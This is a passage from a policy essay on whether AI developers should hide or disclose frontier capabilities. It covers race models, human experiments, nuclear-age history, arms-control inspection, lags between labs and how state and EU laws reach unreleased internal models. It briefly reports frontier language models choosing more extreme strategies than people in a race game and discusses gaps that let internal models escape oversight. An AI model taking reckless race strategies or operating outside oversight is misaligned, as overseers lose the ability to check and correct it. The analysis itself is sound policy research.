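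Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern in the full game. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits. When enmity is high and its technology is reasonably good, the laggard gambles on deploying early, and the leader may also deploy early to act before the laggard can cause a disaster. In that case, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, because a state that has caught up can compete with a weaker version that it understands well, while a laggard has to use its technology at full strength.

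Each state knows the other's position throughout, so the researchers don't compare secrecy with disclosure. But their result complicates the first row of Larkfield's table. Announcing a large lead makes a race safer if the rival sees no chance of winning. If the rival has a system that might work, the same announcement could lead it to use that system too early.

Sharing safety research, which even people who want to hide capabilities often support, can also backfire in this game. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the strongest available version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, they can settle on waiting while one is behind and deploying a weaker version if the laggard catches up. An improvement that cut the risk from 22% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Stafford and colleagues don't conclude that safety research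 is harmful. Larger improvements reduce the danger, and when enmity is high, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions.

### People in an invented AI race

People may not behave as these games assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as competing technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

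In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more money immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player further ahead at the end won a £2 prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. If the winner had chosen it in every round, the probability of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. That probability fell in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen safe development.

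The results supported neither of the researchers' two preregistered predictions. They expected the 90% group to play more safely than the 60% group, but both chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. They also expected people's general taste for risk to predict their choices, and it didn't. A 10% group, added later, chose unsafe development more often, at 64%.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it wasn't significant in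 another version (p = 0.113). If a player had just chosen unsafe development while the rival chose safe, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders slightly more inclined to take risks.

Every player could see both sides' progress, previous choices and accumulated risk, so the experiment didn't test secrecy. The penalty also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. And people playing for a few pounds may not behave like executives with billions of dollars at stake. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), frontier language models played the same game and used more extreme strategies than people did.

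If the imitation effect carries over to companies, a company's disclosures about its precautions may matter as much as those about its abilities. Seeing a company take precautions gives its rivals some reason to be careful too. Without that information, they have to guess how careful others are, and they may cut corners if they expect others to.

### Rivals that can respond

In the 2013 game, each team chooses its level of safety once, but AI companies make such choices continually and can react to one another, which gives disclosure another use. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more capable company advances beyond what safety research can handle, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

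When that risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and they can keep each other to a safe pace. In between, either pattern can last, depending on what each expects of the other. A company that slows down needs to know that its rival has too, and to be able to respond quickly if the rival speeds up again.

Hiding models delays that response. Suppose two companies have agreed to slow to the pace of safety research, which is half their top speed. If one secretly returns to top speed and the other finds out two months later, the first has gained a lead of one month of full-speed work. If the delay is nine months, the lead is four and a half months. The longer the delay, the more a company gains by cheating, and the harder it is to sustain the slower pace.

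In Fudenberg and Koh's version, a hidden model earns nothing and creates no risk until its developer deploys it. A real company can use a sealed model to speed up its own research, so it might gain more from cheating than a company in their game would. In their *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies push development further, and so raise the risk of ruin, when they learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped for good.

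This is the best theoretical argument for disclosure between close rivals, the case where the 2013 game counts most strongly against disclosure. Learning that they are close makes companies reckless if they choose only once, but it can help them hold back if they can keep watching and responding to each other. They need this information regularly, because a rival can't tell from a single announcement whether the company has sped up since.

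### Bluffs, enmity and newcomers

In an open race, both teams know each other's true capabilities, but real companies have reasons to lie about theirs. Suppose Larkfield has a capability of 0.7, its rival has 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If both teams know this, Larkfield sets its safety at 0.4. If Larkfield claims a capability of 1 and the rival believes it, the rival sees no point in lowering its safety below 0.5, and Larkfield can win with a safety of almost 0.7. Larkfield does even better by pretending to have no capability, because the rival then takes every precaution and Larkfield can do the same and still win.

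A sensible rival knows that Larkfield can benefit from either lie, so it discounts whatever Larkfield says. Without verification, the companies may therefore still be in something close to a secret race after a score is published. If an embedded evaluator can confirm the score, the results for open races become more relevant.

Companies may also hide their progress. Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025) models companies that choose whether to reveal a breakthrough made on the way to a final innovation. Excessively large rewards for winning can discourage them from revealing it. If that holds for AI, voluntary disclosure will be least reliable when companies believe the prize is very large.

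The games also treat enmity as fixed, although secrecy and disclosure could both change it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust-building. In the version with capabilities between 0 and 1, a secret race has an average risk of 56% at e = 0.5, but 62% if secrecy makes the teams more suspicious and raises e to 0.75. Disclosure could also raise enmity if the announcement frightened rivals. An open race has an average risk of 42% at e = 0.5, but if disclosure pushed e above about 0.74, it would be riskier than the secret race at e = 0.5. Lower enmity never increases the risk in the 2013 game or in the two later ones about states, so trying to build trust is safer than relying on either secrecy or disclosure.

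Disclosure could also attract new competitors. If a third team of the same kind joins, the average risk of the open race at e = 0.5 rises from 42% to 53%, which is still below the 56% for the original two teams racing in secret. A fourth team raises it to 61%, so in this game two new competitors could cancel the benefit of disclosure.

### Theft

Secrecy helps in these games only if rivals don't find out what is hidden. In the Larkfield example, suppose Larkfield has a capability of 0.9, its rival has 0.8, and enmity is 0.5. Without spying, the rival sets its safety at about 0.53 and loses, while Larkfield wins with a safety of 0.6 and a 40% risk of disaster. If a spy tells the rival about Larkfield's capability and plans, the rival can win by lowering its safety to just under 0.5. Larkfield then loses its lead, and the risk rises to about 50%, which is still below the 80% risk in an open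 race between the same two teams. But if Larkfield suspects the spying, it has a reason to cut its own safety too, which moves both teams towards the open race.

Stealing the weights changes capability as well as knowledge. If the rival's stolen copy makes the two companies equal and both know it, the 2013 game gives the worst possible result, because neither has a lead it can give up to take precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' game, catching up may instead make the laggard more careful, if enmity is high and it was about to gamble. But they add that if states can no longer keep secrets, laggards that were too weak to matter could become dangerous, and a leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it quickly.

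## How rivals have responded to secrecy and to disclosure

The games leave open how much a rival learns despite secrecy and how fast it can copy what it sees. The early nuclear age offers two useful cases. American secrecy hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and Soviet secrecy later led Americans to prepare for missiles that didn't exist.

### The bomb Stalin already knew about

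Congress had to approve funding for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* describes how congressional leaders secretly got $800 million through Congress when only seven or eight members knew about the project. Patterson (1945), a senior War Department official, wrote in a memo that the money came from budgets for the Army engineers and for speeding up war production, and that officials told a House subcommittee about the project only in general terms, in secret sessions. Senator Harry Truman asked about the unexplained spending until the secretary of war persuaded him to stop, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

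Stalin reportedly knew about the Manhattan Project long before Truman did (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). Counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage (*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, Federation of American Scientists, 2014). Yet officials who wrote the project's internal history in 1944 believed they had stopped every serious attempt at espionage (Aftergood, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, 2014). An AI company that has caught some spies could also wrongly believe it has caught them all.

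Before 1941, Soviet officials assumed that nobody could build a fission weapon in the foreseeable future. Högselius and Klüppelberg describe in *Bomb Geographies* how spies' reports of British and American work changed their minds and led the Kremlin to start its own project. The physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin in 1942 that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, which suggested that they were now working on it in secret. A rival could draw a similar conclusion about an AI company that keeps buying chips while its researchers stop publishing.

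The United States kept its wartime atomic bomb project secret partly to stop enemies from speeding up their own, according to a history hosted by FAS. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed everyone that a bomb was possible, and Americans began guessing when another country would have one, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. Stalin had known about the American project for years, but two weeks after Hiroshima he put his security chief in charge of a crash programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 49 months after the first American test.

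This gives some support to the case for silence, because a public demonstration seems to have spurred a rival to act even though it was already well informed. But destroying a city is far more frightening than publishing a test score. The 49 months also don't show how long imitation takes after news alone, because Soviet spies had supplied details of the design.

### The missiles that weren't there

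In 1955 the Soviet air force put on a flying display that made its bomber fleet look much larger than it was. The next year, an American spy plane photographed the airbase that held the entire fleet, and analysts wrongly assumed that other bases held similar numbers of bombers. The United States responded to such estimates by building up its own fleet, which peaked at more than 2,500 bombers.

The same thing happened with missiles. In 1957 a government committee and the US Air Force produced estimates that put the Soviet Union well ahead, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an election issue. The gap did not exist, and even the CIA's lower estimates, which put the United States ahead, far exceeded the real Soviet total.

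Because the arsenal was hidden, the air force could believe the estimate that best supported its budget. An AI company or an army that wants more money could likewise use the estimate of a rival's undisclosed model that best supports its case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. It warns that two states could each overestimate their chances and go to war.

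Forecasters have so far underestimated unreleased AI models more often than they have overestimated them. Secrecy can cause either mistake, but an overestimate is more likely to start a race. The Americans corrected their overestimate with more photographs, without Moscow's help. Photographs of a data centre can't show what the models inside it can do, so a similar mistake about AI could last longer unless the developer helps to correct it.

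### Inspections that help an attacker

Rivals who want to avoid an arms race can agree on limits and inspect each other for compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that they seldom do because inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own side attack or win the race. A deal works only if some level of inspection can catch cheating without endangering the side being inspected.

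In a simplified version of their game, with invented numbers, a state that cheats has a 20% chance of completing a secret weapon in each period. The weapon is worth 10 units more to it than the punishment for getting caught, and the attempt uses up 0.2 units. Keeping the deal is worth 3 units, which the state loses if the weapon works, because everyone then sees it, or if inspectors find the programme first. If they find it with probability p, the state expects to gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.2 = 1.8 and to lose 3 × (0.2 + 0.8p). Cheating therefore no longer benefits the state once p reaches 50%.

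If the secret programme works faster and has a 30% chance of success in each period, the same calculation shows that p, the chance of catching cheating, must be about 90%. Suppose that inspections able to catch more than 70% of cheating would also show the other side where to strike. A deal that was possible with the slower programme would then be impossible with the faster one. Rapid AI progress may make agreements harder in the same way.

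Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had given up its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

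Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so that limit needed no inspectors. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain feared that these inspectors would discover how weak its defences were.

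By this reasoning, large data centres are like battleships. They take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so states could agree to limit them without much inspection. Limiting what models can do is more like limiting aircraft, because the same chips can serve customers or train a stronger model, and an inspector who checks how they are used may learn valuable research methods.

A Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows a way round the problem. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but when they realised they couldn't accept this at home, they settled on inspections at fewer sites and a sensor at a missile factory. The sensor revealed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not how the other missiles worked. A test that runs inside a sealed enclave and sends out only a score would similarly limit what outsiders learn. Coe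 and Vaynman also suggest using a third party that reports only whether a state is complying, provided both sides trust it. An embedded evaluator could take that role more easily between companies than between the United States and China.

The game assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. This assumption is reasonable for battleships but doubtful for AI, because an innocent training run can look much like a forbidden one.

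### Which military secrets states reveal

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) covers weapons and techniques that stop working once an opponent understands them. A state can't deter anyone with such an advantage while keeping it secret, but may lose the advantage by revealing it. The paper finds that whether states reveal it depends on whether they have other ways to do the same job and on how easily the opponent can respond.

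In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines but kept this secret, because it had no good substitute for this ability and thought the Soviet navy could fix the weakness. Long recounts in an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) how a spy ring gave the secret away. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles so its submarines could stay near home. The United States eventually recovered some of its tracking ability, and in the 1980s admirals discussed it openly in Congress. By then they believed Soviet shipyards couldn't build quiet enough submarines even if they knew about the problem, and they hoped to persuade Moscow that it couldn't afford to compete.

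A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft, letting Soviet spies learn that the technology was real while feeding them false details. *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020) recommends the same approach and adds that a weapon kept so secret that nobody has practised using it may fail when needed.

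A list of unpatched software flaws resembles the submarine secret of the 1960s, because the software's makers can fix the flaws once they know about them. No single patch can remove a model's general skill at finding flaws, so the model's owner loses much less by announcing that skill.

The comparison with AI fails in one important way, because a rival that hears about a new AI ability will usually try to copy it rather than counter it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) debated this kind of risk, the spread of technology, in *Correspondence*, a reply to the original article. For an AI developer, the more useful question is therefore how much sooner a disclosure would let a rival build the same thing.

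### How long imitation has taken

The best public data come from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, and from an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. The o3 rows below use Epoch AI's index, and the other rows use SemiAnalysis's own tests.

| Model | First shown | Rival that caught up | Months after first shown | Months after public access |
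|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek R1, open | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Grok 4 (xAI), closed | 6.6 | 2.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot), open | 13.2 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), open | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | December 2025 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), open | 6 | 6 |

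These intervals are approximate. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147.3, with a plausible range of 144 to 154. An open model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 145.8, which is within that range, so an open model may have caught up with o3 six months earlier than the table shows. Companies can also train models to do well on public tests. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

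Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Epoch AI's averages don't show such a trend. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But Cloutier and colleagues time how long open models take to pass the first leading model of an era, by which point the leader has usually released something better, whereas Epoch AI measures how far the best open model is behind the current leader.

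The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model trailed by six to seven months in hacking. In September, Epoch had found a gap of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly.

All these lags are measured from when a model appears in public. Epoch AI's table includes Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", marked as unreleased, but gives it no score, and the table omits unannounced models. The measured lags therefore leave out any lead a developer has in private.

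### News, outputs or methods

An imitator can learn from the news that something works, from the model's outputs, or from published methods. OpenAI provided the first two when it released o1. Some of the methods were also public, since every major laboratory was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models think for longer. We therefore can't tell from how quickly DeepSeek followed o1 which of these helped most.

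OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before selling it. xAI matched o3 less than three months after it went on sale. That left little time to collect o3's outputs, train a frontier model on them and test it, so xAI had probably done most of the work before o3 went on sale.

The mathematics olympiad of July 2025 is a better test, because OpenAI announced its gold-medal score without selling the model or explaining the method. Google DeepMind announced its own gold medal within days, too soon to have copied OpenAI. In November 2025 DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, an open model with gold-level results on the same problems. DeepSeek had no public access to OpenAI's model, although it could study other strong reasoning models.

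Rivals probably also benefit from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In a November Reuters report, one American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in the answer it gave. Comparing similar models trained with and without American outputs would give more convincing evidence than either side's account.

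In most of these cases, rivals were already pursuing the same idea, so they didn't need an announcement to learn that it might work. The cases don't rule out that the news brought them extra money or urgency. They also provide little evidence about breakthroughs that rivals weren't expecting, where the argument for silence is strongest.

### After Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published its test results, but rivals had no general access to the model's outputs. This came close to a deliberate experiment in how rivals respond to disclosure without general access.

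OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.5, to the public on April 23 instead of holding it back, according to Epoch AI's table. It did limit its preview of GPT-5.6 in June, but at the government's request, so this isn't good evidence that Anthropic's example made a competitor more cautious. American officials were clearly interested in the kind of ability Mythos had, as shown by the classified hacking tests and the brief export controls on two later Anthropic models in June.

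Chinese developers kept publishing their models' weights. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, so soon after the Mythos announcement that it must have been nearly finished beforehand. Kimi K3 followed in July, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available by August. The companies did not adopt Anthropic's policy of restricting access, but these releases don't show whether Mythos made them work faster.

They don't seem to have matched Mythos at hacking by then. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Still, Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. That is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look.

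Much of the writing about the rivalry is interpretation, not a record of decisions. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the announcement had not set off the all-out race that critics of disclosure fear. But a government could speed up a secret project without any public sign, and six months is a short time to see the effect of a new budget.

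### Agreeing on limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman suggested measuring models by *perplexity*, which is based on how well a model predicts text, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

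To calculate perplexity, testers give the model a text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next word. Suppose the probabilities for four words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that, 1/4, is their geometric mean. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, so here it is 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

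Coe and Vaynman's work shows why a company could share this measure with competitors at much less risk than a description of its training. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the measure produces a single result and reveals little about how the model works.

On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that relying on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that follows pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could also game the measure by making a model less confident in every prediction, which raises its perplexity without changing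 its best guess for each word.

Kaplan's figures are a useful start because a direct competitor published them within days of the proposal. But even a perfect measure would cover only the models a company submits, so rivals would still need someone to confirm that the company has no better model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Dario Amodei calls for legislation that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier companies, and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Enforcing the wait would require someone outside the company to know when the model was ready. Otherwise, the company could start counting late or not at all. At the latest pace METR measured, a company that cheated on a 90-day wait could use the time to increase its models' time horizon by about 80%. American evaluators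 could catch this at American companies, but they have no access to Chinese ones.

People who play out such agreements in exercises often fail to trust each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on three organisers' recollections of 43 games in which players ran governments and AI companies. Players often cheated on agreements to slow down, and the theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Because the games were designed partly to teach people about the dangers of AI and the organisers relied on memory, the findings are better evidence of how an agreement might fail than of how often it would.

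### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states could restrain one another through threats rather than trust. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those fail, with attacks on its data centres. They argue that fear of sabotage should deter states from trying, and call this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

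The threat works only if each side can tell how close the other is to a dangerous model. A country that underestimates its rival's progress won't act in time, and one that overestimates it might attack a harmless project. Belief in a missile gap cost the United States a lot of money, but a similar mistake under this doctrine could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count preventive war among the main dangers of a race, though they think carefully designed deterrence might be one alternative to racing.

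Disclosure can either reduce or increase the risk of attack. A government that shows it has no dominant model gives its rivals less reason to attack, but a company that announces a model able to automate AI research may convince those rivals that it is time to act. Even routine inspections would help an attacker choose targets, which is the most severe form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. SL5 security also weakens the threat of sabotage, because it is meant to stop the operations the doctrine depends on. A state that can no longer secretly sabotage a model must either do nothing or bomb a data centre.

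Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes sense only if the other side is certain to race, and that each side's behaviour affects the other's. An American government that publicly promises to do whatever it takes to win may therefore provoke China more than a test score would.

### When to conceal and when to disclose

The case for secrecy is strongest when the secret is specific and soon loses its value, such as an unpatched flaw, or when disclosure would point rivals to a method they hadn't considered. Secrecy also has to work against the rival that matters. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, and the people guarding them didn't notice.

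The case for disclosure is stronger than the case for secrecy when rivals are already working on the same idea, as they mostly were with o1, o3 and the olympiad models. Disclosure then teaches rivals little they could use and gives outsiders time to prepare. It also helps when rivals are likely to imagine something worse than the truth, as the Americans did in the 1950s.

The hardest case is a model that is far ahead because of an unexpected breakthrough. Rivals could gain a lot from the news, and a government that favors sabotage might attempt it. But any agreement on limits most needs to include such a model. Confidential reports to an inspector whom both sides trust would work better than a public announcement or complete silence. Two American companies could arrange that now, but the United States and China would first have to agree on an inspector.

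## How far official oversight reaches models that are not released

Officials in California and Europe already have some right to learn about models that companies haven't released, though no inspector has the trust of both Washington and Beijing. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it can comply.

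### What companies have to report

The two state laws treat internal use in almost the same way. A company must publish a report on a frontier model before offering it to outsiders. For models that only its own staff use, it sends officials confidential summaries of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. As the California Assembly's analysis shows, the definition covers developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it, so it can apply to a model that never leaves the company.

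Companies must also publish a safety framework. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says the framework must describe how a company secures unreleased weights and governs internal use. The public can therefore read a company's general rules for its internal models, but not its findings about any of those models.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how these laws treat internal use. It predates the final text of New York's law, so the table also draws on Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which describes that text.

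| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, but the law doesn't define "extensive" internal use | Yes, with the same undefined term | Probably, but the wording is untested |
| What must the company report? | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use; critical safety incidents | The same, plus a statement of who it is and who owns it | A general safety framework and serious incidents; detailed reports only for models on the market |
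| To whom? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| How often? | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Every three months or on an agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours | When the company judges that a model has changed materially; after each serious incident |
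| Who checks it? | Nobody independent; the attorney general can sue | Nobody independent; the new office and the attorney general enforce the law | The Commission can request documents but relies mainly on the company's account |

Companies have presumably been sending summaries to California since early 2026, but the public has no right to read them because the California Legislature exempted them from public records requests. Officials may pass them to legislators, the governor or federal agencies. The state's first annual report, due on January 1, 2027, will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. New York's law isn't in force yet, so the state can't have received any summaries under it.

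Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to send the summaries. Safe Superintelligence had not released a product by July 2026, so it probably falls below that threshold, however strong its models are.

New York may end up with the stronger law because its new office can write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies this power as a feature of the final law. The office could use it to define extensive internal use or to require more detail in the summaries.

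### How an internal model can escape the rules

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, compliance at fixed dates and missing information. They trace all three to rules for ordinary products, which a company develops, tests and then sells. But an AI company can use a model for important work while still developing it, and may never sell it.

The scope of oversight is unclear because companies can call the same activity research or use. Larkfield's sealed model writes most of the company's research code, but Larkfield could say it is still testing the model. Both state laws require a company to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law specifies whether "extensively" depends on the hours of use, the number of staff or how much the company relies on the results.

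The EU's wording is broader but harder to interpret. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the exemption shouldn't cover a company that uses a model to speed up its commercial AI development. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, so Kwon and Casper expect most working internal models to count. A company could dispute this, because explanatory passages don't create duties by themselves.

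Fixed reporting dates leave a gap because staff can change an internal model every day, without the pauses that a public release imposes. The states rely on quarterly summaries and let each company write its own criteria for when a changed model needs new disclosures. Suppose Larkfield's criterion is a 5% rise in a test score from one version to the next, and each weekly version scores 2% higher than the last. No version meets the criterion, yet after 12 weeks the score is 27% higher. If Larkfield had to compare each version with the last one it reported, the model would meet the criterion in the third week.

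The EU's code lists events that should prompt a new assessment, such as giving a model more tools or computing power to work with. These triggers suit a constantly changing model better than fixed dates. But a company has to update its report only when it has reason to think the changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety argument, and the company makes that judgement itself.

Missing information is the hardest gap to close. When a company sells a model, regulators hear about problems from customers who complain, researchers who test it and journalists who write about it, even if the company says nothing. Regulators don't have these sources when the company withholds the model.

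Kwon and Casper give the example of a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights from any developer of advanced AI. But officials would first need to know that the developer has a model the law covers. They would learn this from the model's training, abilities and uses, which they couldn't compel the company to reveal until they knew the law covered it. The bill also bans deploying models without complying, but the ban applies only once a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could break the law for years by running a powerful internal model, and officials might find out only if an employee told them.

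New York partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to identify themselves. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, they must file a statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, for closely held companies, ownership information, but it doesn't list the company's models.

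The EU comes closer to a register of models. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing a threshold of training computation, or of learning that it will do so. Officials could therefore hear about a large model before training ends. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, and Larkfield would describe its sealed model that way.

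The circular problem Kwon and Casper describe is real, but it is less of an obstacle with famous companies. A regulator can ask each of the few frontier developers to list every model stronger than its best public one, without knowing the models' names. Officials mainly lack a law that obliges companies to answer and a way to check the answers.

Employees could provide a check. SB 53 protects staff who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer with other duties may not qualify. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for these staff to raise concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law, although the National Law Review describes a ban on retaliation. Since keeping a model secret isn't in itself illegal, an employee who knows only that the model exists may have no violation to report.

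Kwon and Casper suggest tying duties to how a company uses a model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Officials would still depend on the company to describe those uses. A threshold based on the total computing power a company uses to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could miss a small, dangerous model and catch a large, harmless one.

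### What Congress might change

Members of Congress have made three major proposals, none of which is law. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ greatly in how much they would affect models that developers don't intend to release.

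The SAFE AI Act would change the most. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Under this rule, officials would have tested Larkfield's January model before staff used it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

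Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the act in November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. At the latest pace METR measured, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

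Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is a strong control on products, but like the 30-day review in Trump's June order, it applies only when a company plans a release. Schiff seems aware that products aren't the only danger. In September, he argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors inside companies were among the most promising ideas, and that the law should require them at every company.

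Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the original version, from July, included risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. A company-wide audit could cover unreleased models that a release licence would miss, but only if the auditor had a right to see every model the company had trained.

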